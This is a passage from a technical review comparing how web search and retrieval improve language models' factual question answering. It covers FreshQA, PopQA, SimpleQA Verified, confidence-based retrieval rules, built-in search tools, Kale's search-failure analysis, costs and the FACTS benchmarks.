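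Even with relaxed grading, comparing FreshPrompt with the closed-book baseline doesn't isolate the effect of search results. Closed-book GPT-4 got no demonstrations, so switching to FreshPrompt added search results, five demonstrations, reasoning before the answer and a set way of phrasing the answer all at once. GPT-4 had access to the current date in both conditions, but the paper doesn't list the date as available to closed-book GPT-3.5, so a small part of that model's gain may come from knowing the date.

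The missing comparison would use the same five questions and answers as demonstrations but leave out all the search results. Without it, the breakdown by the age of the facts gives the best indication of what search contributed. The paper's percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers from GPT-4 under Relaxed grading:

| Questions | Closed-book | FreshPrompt | Extra correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
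| Facts since 2022 (235) | 35 | 168 | 133 |
| Facts from before 2022 (141) | 114 | 128 | 14 |
| False premises (124) | 83 | 93 | 10 |
| All (500) | 232 | 389 | 157 |

Of the 157 extra correct answers, 133 were about facts from 2022 or later, after GPT-4's stated cutoff of September 2021. Demonstrations can't supply such facts. When PaLM 540B got demonstrations without search, its Relaxed accuracy on this group of questions rose by 3.4 points, which would be eight questions.

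Demonstrations might also have made GPT-4 refuse less often, but its guesses would rarely have been right. Flan-PaLM and Codex, which usually gave short, direct answers, scored only about 12% on facts since 2022. Search must therefore account for most of the 133.

The 24 extra answers in the other two groups are harder to attribute to search. GPT-4 may have learned many of the older facts in training, and demonstrations alone might have drawn them out, as they did with PaLM. Some of the FreshPrompt demonstrations also show the model how to reject a false premise. Under Strict grading, these two groups account for 89 of the 235 extra correct answers, so the Strict gain depends more on factors other than search.

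The variants with different amounts of evidence all use five demonstrations, so comparing them gives a lower bound on how much the evidence helps. Going from one piece of evidence to 15 added 16.2 points under Strict and 11.8 under Relaxed. The first piece surely helped too, but its effect is mixed up with that of the demonstrations.

Another weakness is that the people who designed the method also graded the answers, and could often have told from an answer's opening phrase which system wrote it. But the grading rules left little room for judgement and the two graders rarely disagreed, so this probably had little effect on the 30-point gain.

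### Newer models gain less on the same test

Several groups have since run FreshQA with and without search, using automatic graders. In February 2024, Vu and colleagues repeated their test with a newer GPT-4 and two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-2 70B. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with built-in search, meaning a search tool run by the model's provider. All figures below use Relaxed grading.

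| Test | Model | Closed-book | With search | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FreshPrompt, April 2023 | GPT-4 | 46.4% | 77.8% | 31.4 |
| FreshPrompt, February 2024 | GPT-4 (newer version) | 63.0% | 80.6% | 17.6 |
| | Mixtral 8x7B | 39.2% | 73.8% | 34.6 |
| | Llama-2 70B | 36.8% | 53.8% | 17.0 |
| Built-in search, 2026 | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 74.0% | 14.0 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 45.8% | 62.8% | 17.0 |
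| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.0% | 75.2% | 14.2 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.6% | 75.6% | 13.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.6% | 75.2% | 22.6 |

GPT-4's gain from search nearly halved within ten months. Its accuracy with search barely changed, but its accuracy without search rose by 16.6 points, mainly because the newer version's training data ran to April 2023. Search still raised accuracy from 26.0% to 67.7% on questions with fast-changing answers. On questions with answers that never change, GPT-4 already scored 92.7% without it.

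Mixtral started almost 24 points behind the newer GPT-4, gained twice as much, and finished within seven points of it. Llama-2 gained much less, although its closed-book score was similar to Mixtral's. It got only five pieces of evidence because 15 would not fit within its 4,097-token limit. More than half of its extra correct answers were on false-premise questions, where its accuracy rose from 40.3% to 76.6%. On fast-changing questions it reached only 25.2%. The demonstrations seem to explain at least part of the false-premise gain, because they showed Llama-2 how to reject a bad question even when it could make little use of the evidence.

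The five models in the 2026 test gained 16.2 points on average with their providers' own search tools, from 56.4% to 72.6%. Aboah Boateng and colleagues kept the prompts fixed, so unlike in the FreshPrompt tests, a change in demonstrations can't explain the gain. They also gave the models results from two outside search services, which is closer to what FreshPrompt does. The average rose by 11.6 points with BrightData and 10.9 with Serper. They suggest these gains were smaller because the providers' own tools may have fresher or better indexes.

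Higher closed-book scores explain only part of the decline. FreshPrompt eliminated 59% of GPT-4's closed-book errors in 2023 and 48% in 2024, while built-in search eliminated 37% on average in 2026. The questions that models still miss without search may be harder to answer with it too. FreshPrompt may also have benefited from demonstrations written for FreshQA, which a general search tool doesn't have. The answers, graders and models all changed between the tests, so these figures can't show which explanation matters more.

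None of the five models is from 2026, and the gain is probably smaller for newer ones. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 72.2% on FreshQA without internet access, about the same as the five models averaged with built-in search.

Search still helps very small models on this test, but mostly with facts that never change. *Search From the Start* (2026) trained models with 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters to use search, which goes beyond prompting. It tested them on the April 2026 edition without demonstrations. Search raised the smaller model's accuracy from 6.0% to 21.8% and the larger model's from 8.4% to 26.4%. Both scored only 9.1% on fast-changing questions and under 7% on questions with false premises, compared with 34.6% and 42.6% on never-changing facts.

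The gain from search on FreshQA has shrunk more because the test reuses questions than because search helps less. On questions that Zhang and colleagues wrote about news from late 2025, allowing one search and up to five page visits raised GPT-5.2's score from 21.5% to 62.5% and GPT-4.1's from 14.0% to 62.5%. Those gains of 41.0 and 48.5 points are larger than GPT-4's Relaxed gain in 2023.

Systems with search can now also do well on very recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots on 2,100 questions based on the same day's BBC reporting, and the best scored over 90%. The questions were multiple-choice, which makes them easier than FreshQA's. Vu's group has since built a harder test, *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), from questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful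 results. GPT-4.1 got almost none of the hardest set right.

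## Rare facts, and searching only when needed

A later knowledge cutoff helps a model with news but not necessarily with old facts that few people write about. To study such facts, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) introduces PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects that range from famous to obscure. The paper uses it to test how much retrieved text helps and whether a program can predict which questions need it.

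### PopQA

The questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object. For example, the relationship "director" links the film *Black* to Sanjay Leela Bhansali. Mallen and colleagues chose 16 relationships, such as occupation, author and capital, and wrote a question template for each. Filling in a subject gives a question like "Who was the director of Black?" An answer counts as correct if it contains any of the objects Wikidata lists.

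They measure popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Kandpal and colleagues count mentions in training documents, which is more direct, but outsiders can't do this for a model whose training data are secret. Page views are public, and a program can look them up before the model answers.

GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly without retrieved text. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it scored 19%, while GPT-Neo, a family of open models, scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-3, which got no demonstrations while the open models got 15. But the two GPT-Neo models had the same prompts, and their scores differed by only one point.

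Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Models did well on questions about which country something is in, even when the subject was obscure, because they could often guess the country from the name.

### One paragraph from Wikipedia

Mallen and colleagues added a single paragraph from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia to the prompt, rather than live search results. They picked the paragraph using either BM25 or Contriever, a neural network that compares texts by meaning. Wikipedia is smaller and cleaner than the web, so live search could do better or worse.

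Adding a paragraph retrieved by Contriever raised GPT-3's accuracy by 7 points, with most of the gain on less popular subjects. Neither prompt included demonstrations, so they can't explain any of this gain, though they might explain some of FreshPrompt's. Retrieval helped smaller models more, and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with a retrieved paragraph beat GPT-3 without one.

The 7 points are the difference between the answers that retrieval corrected and those it spoiled:

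| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right both times | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong alone, right with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Right alone, wrong with the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

These figures imply that a paragraph with the answer raised GPT-3's accuracy from about 51% to 84%, while a paragraph without it lowered accuracy from about 22% to 10%. The retriever found the answer for only 42% of the questions, so better retrieval could have added much more than 7 points.

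Most of the retrieved paragraphs that Mallen and colleagues show to be harmful are about the wrong subject. For the question about *Black*, the retriever returned a biography of the American director Noel Black, and GPT-3 gave his name. For a question about the singer-songwriter Michael Shelley, it returned a paragraph about a mathematician of the same name. GPT-3 had answered both questions correctly without retrieval.

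### Retrieving below a popularity threshold

Retrieval helps most with rare subjects, and most of the errors it introduces are on popular ones, so Mallen and colleagues tried retrieving a paragraph only when the subject's popularity was below a threshold. Each of the 16 relationships has its own threshold, since a model may know the countries of obscure places but not the directors of obscure films. The team chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on three quarters of the questions, tested them on the remaining quarter, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

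The best version used Contriever below the threshold and GenRead above it. It reached 46.5%, which is 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. With GenRead, the model writes its own background passage before answering, so part of the gain may come from that extra step.

With BM25, GPT-3 needed retrieval for only 40% of questions. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters needed it for nearly all of them because their answers without it were too often wrong, and the rule hardly improved their accuracy.

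The rule would be harder to use on real questions. PopQA's templates reveal the subject and the relationship, whereas a user's question may have several subjects or a relationship with no threshold. Choosing the thresholds also takes thousands of questions with known answers.

### What the GPT-3 experiments cost

Mallen and colleagues list what they paid OpenAI for each method, averaged over two versions of GPT-3:

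| Method | Cost per 1,000 questions |
| --- | --- |
| Question alone | $0.46 |
| With a BM25 paragraph | $2.80 |
| With a Contriever paragraph | $3.08 |
| With a GenRead passage | $3.25 |

Adding one paragraph retrieved by Contriever to the prompt made the bill almost seven times as large. For every 1,000 questions, it added $2.62 and produced about 70 more correct answers, or 3.7 cents per extra correct answer. These costs cover only the model's tokens, because the team ran the retrieval itself and paid no search fee.

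The popularity rule cut GPT-3's cost by about half. Retrieving with BM25 for 40% of questions and asking the rest without retrieval would cost about $1.40 per 1,000 questions, half the price of always using BM25. The most accurate version, which scored 46.5%, can't have saved this much, because it used Contriever for some questions and GenRead for the others, and both cost more than $3 per 1,000.

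Demonstrations also cost money, because the program sends them again with every question. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 no demonstrations because they estimated that including 15 in each prompt would have raised the total cost of the GPT-3 experiments from $275 to more than $3,000.

### How well newer models know rare facts

Closed-book models answer many more obscure questions correctly now than in 2022. A common test is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024 with 4,326 short questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates and correcting or dropping questions with doubtful answers. One remaining question asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 basketball season (the answer is 25).

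The table gives some of their closed-book results from 2025. A model can decline to answer, so the last column counts only the questions it attempted.

| Model | Correct, all questions | Attempted | Correct, attempted questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 98.9% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 94.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 97.0% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 54.1% |
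| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 40.4% | 42.8% |

Google DeepMind (2025) later reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in its own test. These scores don't measure the share of all rare facts that the models know. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three earlier models had missed, which makes the test harder. But the questions have been public since 2024, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. Epoch AI suspects this of Qwen3-Max-Instruct, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group's page about its own runs of the test.

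Models can also score low because they decline to answer. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that wrong guesses carry no penalty, and the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. Refusals are useful in a system that can search, because they show which questions need searching. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question and got 44% of its attempts wrong, so its refusals would have triggered very few of the searches it needed.

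Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools reach "near perfect performance" on SimpleQA Verified, but they don't give a figure. If that means close to 100%, search would add about 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and under 30 for Gemini 3 Pro. But the test is unusually favourable to search. They used models with search to check the answer key, and they removed questions if sources disagreed or if the source pages came from publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their sites. Real questions about obscure subjects often have conflicting or inaccessible sources.

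Google's tests also show progress with and without search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test of 2,104 questions that reflect users' interests and have answers in Wikipedia. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on this test and 55% fewer on the companion test with search.

### What models can say about random subjects

A question set can test only the facts its makers thought to ask about. In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski (*Beyond Questions*, 2026) instead gave 20 models the names of 500 random Wikipedia subjects and asked for everything the models knew about them. They compared the models' statements with about 110 facts per subject, which another model had extracted from Wikipedia and web snippets.

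Gemini 3 Flash gave the largest share of these facts, but that was only 34.9%, and the collected web pages supported only 64.0% of its statements. GPT-5.4 gave 26.4% of the facts, but the pages supported 84.4% of its statements.

The models could probably give more correct facts than this, because the prompt suggested five to ten facts for less popular subjects, and a model may leave out a fact that it would give if asked directly. But when Giordano and Razniewski asked for longer lists, GPT-5.4's combined score for coverage and accuracy soon levelled off.

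Among the ten open models, larger ones had clearly better combined scores (the scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the logarithm of size). This suggests that size helps with moderately obscure subjects more than the PopQA results implied. These subjects are not the rarest, since each had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

The models also did not reliably indicate when they lacked information. Given 100 made-up subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait", GPT-5.4 produced statements on 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 on 43 and Llama 4 Scout on 91. A program that searches only when the model indicates a gap would miss many of these cases.

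### Using the model's confidence

Most recent rules therefore measure the model's uncertainty instead of relying on refusals or the subject's popularity. A common method has the model write a closed-book answer, computes the average log-probability of its tokens, and retrieves if the average is low.

*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) tested this with Qwen3, a family of open models. In some tests, each question came with a small pool of passages that usually included the answer, while in others the program had to search 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows accuracy with no passages and with five, and how many answers the passages corrected and how many they made wrong.

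| Questions, model size and source | Closed-book | Five passages | Corrected | Spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, 8 billion, small pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| TriviaQA, 8 billion, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA, 32 billion, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Natural Questions, 8 billion, Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| Natural Questions, 32 billion, Wikipedia | 34.8% | 34.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

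Reading Wikipedia passages lowered the larger model's score on TriviaQA by 6.6 points. The model could already answer many of the questions without them, and the passages introduced more errors than they fixed. The near-perfect results with search on SimpleQA Verified show that stronger models with better search tools can largely avoid this problem, at least on questions with clear answers.

The last two columns also show the most that any rule for when to retrieve could gain. A perfect rule would get a question right whenever either method did, so its accuracy would be the closed-book score plus the corrected share, or equivalently the score with passages plus the spoiled share. It would therefore beat the better of "always retrieve" and "never retrieve" by exactly the smaller of the two shares. For the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, that is 13.2 points with Wikipedia but only 3.7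 with the small pools. For GPT-3 with Contriever on PopQA, it would be 10 points.

Dong and colleagues compared the confidence rule with simple policies, such as retrieving for a random half of the questions, under the same limit on the average number of passages per question. When the limit was half a passage or less, the confidence rule did better in all seven of their main settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. When the limit was one passage or more, it had a substantial advantage in only two of the four Wikipedia settings and in none of the others. The largest gain at these higher limits was 5.1 points, for the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA.

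Confidence predicted fairly well whether a first passage would help, but it was little better than chance at predicting whether five passages would be better than one. With the small pools, always reading two or three passages worked at least as well as the confidence rule.

The rule also takes time, since the model must write a closed-book answer to every question. For the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA with small pools, writing that answer took 107 milliseconds on average, while retrieving and reading one passage took 146. The rule therefore saves time only if it skips retrieval for more than 73% of questions (107 ÷ 146). When compared at equal time, the rule kept its gains in three of the seven settings, all with Wikipedia. But Dong and colleagues assumed that fetching a passage took only 18 milliseconds. Live web search is usually slower and often carries a fee, so skipping it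 would save more.

### AB-RAG

*AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) uses a confidence score to decide how much to retrieve. The program always starts with five passages, so it never skips retrieval. The model answers, and if the score is below 0.6, the program adds five more passages and asks again, for up to three rounds. In one example, the score rose from 0.41 with five passages to 0.79 with ten, and the answer changed from wrong to right.

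The confidence score is a weighted sum of three signals:

- The model's certainty has a weight of 0.7. It is the average probability of the answer's tokens, or, for commercial models that don't reveal probabilities, the share of three sampled answers that agree.
- The spread of the passages' relevance scores has a weight of 0.25. A wide spread suggests that the program could tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones.
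- The similarity between the answer and the passages has a weight of only 0.05, because it turned out to be useless for short answers.

AB-RAG raised Claude Haiku's exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA to 40.0%, from 35.5% with a system that retrieves a fixed number of passages. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on HotpotQA from 39.5% to 45.0%. Claude Haiku gained only 0.5 points on HotpotQA, and the even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B gained nothing. Each test had 200 questions, so the TriviaQA gain is nine answers. The 95% confidence interval for the 40.0% runs from 33.5% to 47.0%, which includes the fixed system's score.

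AB-RAG also cost more. Kamthan estimates the TriviaQA run at $1.42, against $0.86 for the fixed system. The difference is about six cents per extra correct answer. Both runs sampled three answers each time to measure confidence. A fixed system doesn't need to do this and could have answered the same questions for about $0.29.

The confidence score may be more useful for deciding when to abstain. On TriviaQA, 57.6% of Claude Haiku's high-confidence answers were correct, and none of its 61 low-confidence answers were. These figures probably overstate how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Exact-match grading marks "Wichita, Kansas" wrong when the key has "Wichita", and wordy answers are also more likely to differ between samples, so the score may partly detect wordiness. Kamthan also adjusted the signals after seeing how well they worked in these same experiments.

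### Other signals, and what they miss

Other recent rules try to detect uncertainty more reliably. In *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025), the model writes a short draft, and a small gap between the scores of its two most likely next tokens triggers retrieval. This worked better than entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over all possible tokens, because newer chat models often have low entropy even when they are wrong. PopQA was still difficult because retrieval for an obscure name often returns a similar but wrong subject.

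*Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) proposes a more direct successor to the popularity rule. A small add-on model reads the language model's internal activations and estimates how often the relevant facts occurred in training. If the estimate is low, the program retrieves documents. This method doesn't need page views or a draft answer, but it needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

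Developers can also train a separate classifier to sort questions into those that need no retrieval, one retrieval or several. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) points out that a classifier trained for one language model may not work with another, because models differ in which questions they can answer without retrieval. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes methods that compare answers from several models or in several languages, and others that train the model to request a search.

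A system that decides to search still needs a way to tell whether to trust the result. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that standard confidence measures may not drop when the retrieved text contradicts the model's answer.

All these signals also work poorly for facts that have changed. Brad Pitt's Wikipedia page gets many views, and a model may be confident about his latest film because its training data mentioned it often. A rule based on popularity or confidence could then skip the search and return an outdated answer. A developer whose users ask about both rare and recent facts would need a separate check for questions whose answers change.

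## Search as a tool that the model calls itself

Mallen, Dong, Kamthan and their colleagues tested popularity and confidence rules that are applied outside the model to determine when to retrieve. Most commercial models can now decide for themselves when to search. With built-in search, the developer only makes a search tool available, the model chooses whether to use it, and the provider runs the search.

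### How a built-in search runs

The process has four steps:

1. The developer's program sends the user's question, along with a setting that switches the search tool on. As Microsoft's *Web search* puts it, "The model decides whether to call the tool".
2. The model reads the question and writes either an answer or a search call, which is a short piece of structured text containing a query in the model's own words.
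3. If it writes a call, the provider's server runs the search and adds the results to the model's input.
4. The model reads the question and the results together, then answers or writes another query. This continues until it answers or reaches a limit that the developer has set.

To answer the question about the Wimbledon women's champion, for example, the model could search for her name first and then for her country, which FreshPrompt can't do.

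Developers can still limit the number of searches, list allowed or blocked websites and give the user's location, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation. In versions of the tool since February 2026, Claude can also write code to filter the results before reading them. OpenAI lets developers set how much search text the model receives. For questions that need several sources, OpenAI's *Web search* recommends a reasoning model, which can refine its searches as it reads.

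A developer can also let the model call the developer's own search function. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, this function runs in the developer's application, while built-in search runs on Anthropic's servers. The model still decides when to search, but the developer chooses the search engine.

In a pipeline like FreshPrompt, the developer makes all these decisions in advance, and the program searches for every question. It never skips a needed search, but the developer also pays for searches the model could have done without, and the program can't reword a query that fails. A model with built-in search can avoid unnecessary searches and recover from a bad query, but it may fail to search when it should.

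### Older facts

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measured how well four commercial models handle these decisions. Its current version reports experiments from 15 to 20 August 2026, and none of the four models was among the strongest by then.

The first test has 783 questions about facts from before the models' cutoffs, such as "Who was the president of Mozambique in 1996?" Kale took them from an existing set of questions about facts tied to dates and removed duplicates, ambiguous questions and any that needed more than one lookup. Each model answered every question with search off and again with search on, when it could search at most twice. The prompt asked for a short answer and a confidence score from 0 to 1, and didn't mention searching. An answer counted as correct if it matched the listed answer or an accepted variant.

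| Model | Closed-book | With built-in search | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 32.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 13.7 |

This is a cleaner comparison than FreshPrompt's because only the search tool changed. The two smaller models gained more than twice as many points on average as the larger ones, mostly because they had more errors to correct. Search eliminated 51% to 68% of each model's errors.

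The gains for the two larger models are less certain because Kale's accuracy scores for them conflict with the tables of how answers changed on questions for which each model searched. GPT-5's table lists 418 questions that it got wrong without search, but at 75.5% accuracy it could have got only about 192 wrong. Sonnet 4.6's table lists 372, but at its reported accuracy the most possible is about 211. The mismatch is smaller for GPT-5-mini, whose table lists 143 errors after searching when its score means there could be at most 121.

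Haiku's table does agree with its overall scores. Haiku searched for 681 of the 783 questions:

| Haiku's closed-book answer | Right with search | Wrong with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong | 295 | 143 |

Haiku's decisions about when to search partly reflected what it knew. Its closed-book accuracy was 36% on the questions it chose to search for, compared with about 79% on the other 102. But it searched for 87% of these questions about older facts, including 243 that it had answered correctly without search. That was close to the 91% rate for the changed facts in Kale's second test.

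Better decisions about when to search would have helped Haiku only a little. With search available, it got 198 questions wrong. Searching turned 33 correct answers into wrong ones, and Haiku didn't search on about 22 other questions. It got the remaining 143 wrong both with and without searching.

On the questions for which Haiku searched, its accuracy rose from 36% closed-book to 74%. Kale concludes that unnecessary searches can do harm, because accuracy fell as the number of searches rose. Haiku, for example, scored 78.6% with no search, 77.7% with one and 35.1% with two. But these three groups of questions differed in difficulty, because Haiku searched mainly on questions it couldn't answer correctly without searching.

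### Changed facts, and a simple Google pipeline

For the second test, Kale turned some of the older questions into questions about the present. For example, a question about who ran a company in 2021 would become one about who runs it now. Kale kept 288 questions whose answers had changed after the latest of the models' training cutoffs, so no model could have learned the current answers in training. Every answer that a model gave without searching was wrong.

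Kale ran these questions through built-in search, again with at most two searches, and through a simple external pipeline. The pipeline searches Google, takes the titles and snippets of the top two results and has the model summarise them. The same model then answers using the summary, with its built-in search switched off.

| Model | Questions it searched for | Correct with built-in search | Correct with Google pipeline |
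| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

The pipeline beat built-in search by 19 to 25 points with every model, far more than the margins of error of five to seven points. It ran only one search and opened no pages.

Part of the gap comes from questions for which the models didn't search. GPT-5-mini didn't search for 12.5% of the questions and got all of those wrong. If it had searched for them and done as well as on the rest, it would have scored about 78%, closing half of its gap with the pipeline. By the same calculation, the other three models would have closed only a fifth to a third of theirs.

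The rest must come from the search itself or from how the model used the results, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most. The pipeline uses Google, while each provider has its own search system. The pipeline also gives the model a summary of two snippets, written in an extra model call, instead of whatever the provider's tool returns.

The cap of two searches may also have lowered the built-in scores. Anthropic says a simple fact lookup usually takes one to three searches, and that a search beyond the limit returns an error. But Haiku used its second search on only eight of the 288 questions, so the cap can't explain much of its 24.5-point gap. The other three models searched twice on 56 to 98 questions, so a higher limit could have helped them more.

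The models were less accurate when they searched a second time. GPT-5-mini got 83.8% of questions right when it searched once and 68.4% when it searched twice. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 76.1% and 26.6%. Kale takes this as evidence of diminishing returns and suggests a limit of one search for stable facts. But the models probably searched again because the first results hadn't answered the question. With a limit of one, GPT-5-mini might have missed many of the questions it got right after two searches.

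Kale's questions also suit the pipeline unusually well. The pipeline reads Google's top two results, and the questions were meant to be answerable from the top one or two results of an ordinary web search. The people checking the questions could use Google or Bing to confirm this. The pipeline would probably do much worse on multi-step questions, which often need more than one search.

The Claude models had a further handicap because Kale used the March 2025 version of Anthropic's search tool, which predates the version that lets Claude filter results.

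Aboah Boateng and colleagues found the opposite on FreshQA, where models gained more from their providers' tools than from outside search services, so Kale's results don't show that external pipelines are better in general. Built-in search can still miss facts that are easy to find, since one Google search was enough for at least 85% of Kale's questions. Kale's recommendation to use external tools for applications that depend on live information is reasonable for simple questions like these.

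### Why searches failed

Two annotators examined samples of wrong answers that the models gave after searching and sorted them by cause. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Cause | Share of errors, older facts | Share of errors, changed facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor query | 50–60% | 39–47% |
| Poor sources | 23–40% | 40–53% |
| Good evidence used wrongly | 11–17% | 7–16% |

Asked to name the chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016, one model searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and gave a later chief executive. For the question about Mozambique's president in 1996, the model wrote a good query but relied on a 1975 *New York Times* article and named the country's first president, Samora Machel, instead of Joaquim Chissano. In an example of the third kind of error, a model found Wikipedia's list of Olympic host cities but named Tokyo instead of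 Paris as the latest Summer host.

The exact percentages are unreliable. Kale reports sampling 150 wrong answers per model on the older facts, but the overall scores imply that every model except Haiku made fewer than 150 errors. GPT-5's three shares for changed facts add up to 106.8%. The annotators also recorded only the earliest fault that could explain an error, so an answer with both a poor query and a misread source counted only as a poor query.

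Haiku did make enough errors for both samples, and its results follow the same pattern. It misused good evidence in 14.7% of its sampled errors on older facts and 12.7% of those on changed facts. On Natural Questions in 2022, by contrast, Google usually found the answer but Gopher often missed it. Newer models read the evidence much better, at least when the question needs one simple fact, so a larger share of the remaining errors comes from the search.

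It makes sense that the problem shifts from poor queries to poor sources when facts have changed. A question about who currently holds a post is easy to turn into a query, but an old page about the previous holder can match that query just as well.

### Confidence after searching

Kale also tested how well the models' stated confidence predicted whether their answers were correct. One measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. For example, a group of answers given with a confidence of 0.8 has an error of zero if 80% of them are correct.

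| Model | Calibration error, closed-book | Calibration error, with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The error rose for all four models on the older facts, even though they answered more questions correctly. Kale concludes that models become overconfident once they can search. The wording used to ask for a confidence score probably isn't the reason, because a second wording gave similar scores on 100 questions (correlations of 0.84 to 0.88).

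But overconfidence alone can't produce calibration errors this large. GPT-5-mini was right 84.6% of the time with search, so if it had claimed complete certainty about every answer, its calibration error would have been 0.154, not 0.27. The calibration errors for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 are also well above the 0.093 and 0.132 that complete certainty would give. Either the models were underconfident about some correct answers, or Kale calculated calibration error and accuracy on different sets of answers.

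If the figures are right, the model's stated confidence was a less reliable guide after searching, whether it was too high or too low. A program that uses confidence to decide whether to search should therefore record it before the model has access to search results. Kale suggests combining confidence with other signals, such as whether several sources agree.

### Search fees

OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $10 per 1,000 searches. Each model made between 738 and 844 searches for the 783 older facts, so the fee was about one cent per question.

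For questions about changed facts, Kale reports search fees of 0.9 to 1.5 cents per question. The 1.5-cent figure, for GPT-5, is probably too high because it is based on 439 searches, while Kale's breakdown of questions with one and two searches gives 352, or about 1.2 cents per question. These fees exclude the cost of the extra tokens that the model reads and writes when it searches.

Based on the headline gains on older facts, search fees come to about three cents per extra correct answer for the two smaller models and about seven cents for the larger ones. Searching costs about the same for a large model but corrects fewer of its answers. The seven-cent figure is uncertain because Kale's results for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 conflict.

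### The same search engine for every model

Kale's scores depend on each provider's search system as well as its model. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) avoids this by giving every model the same search tool. When a model calls the tool, the program sends the query to Brave, an independent search engine, and adds the results to the model's input. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, runs the tests and keeps about half the questions private.

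Each question in FACTS Parametric, the suite's closed-book test, is about a single fact, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Google DeepMind kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer without search, then had three people check each one.

The companion test with search, FACTS Search, has 1,884 questions, most of them multi-step:

- 932 questions replace a name with a description. "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" could become a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse.
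- 356 questions combine facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.
- 328 questions come from people whom Google DeepMind told to write questions that the first page of search results wouldn't answer directly.
- 268 questions combine several Wikipedia articles. One asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years.

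Google DeepMind removed questions whose answers might change within five years, so the test covers rare facts and combinations of facts but not recent news. It also removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search.

The table gives the results from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, with the average number of searches per question.

| Model | Closed-book test | Search test | Declined on search test | Searches per question |
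| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 3.39 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 4.28 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 5.4% | 4.50 |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 7.3% | 4.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 3.98 |
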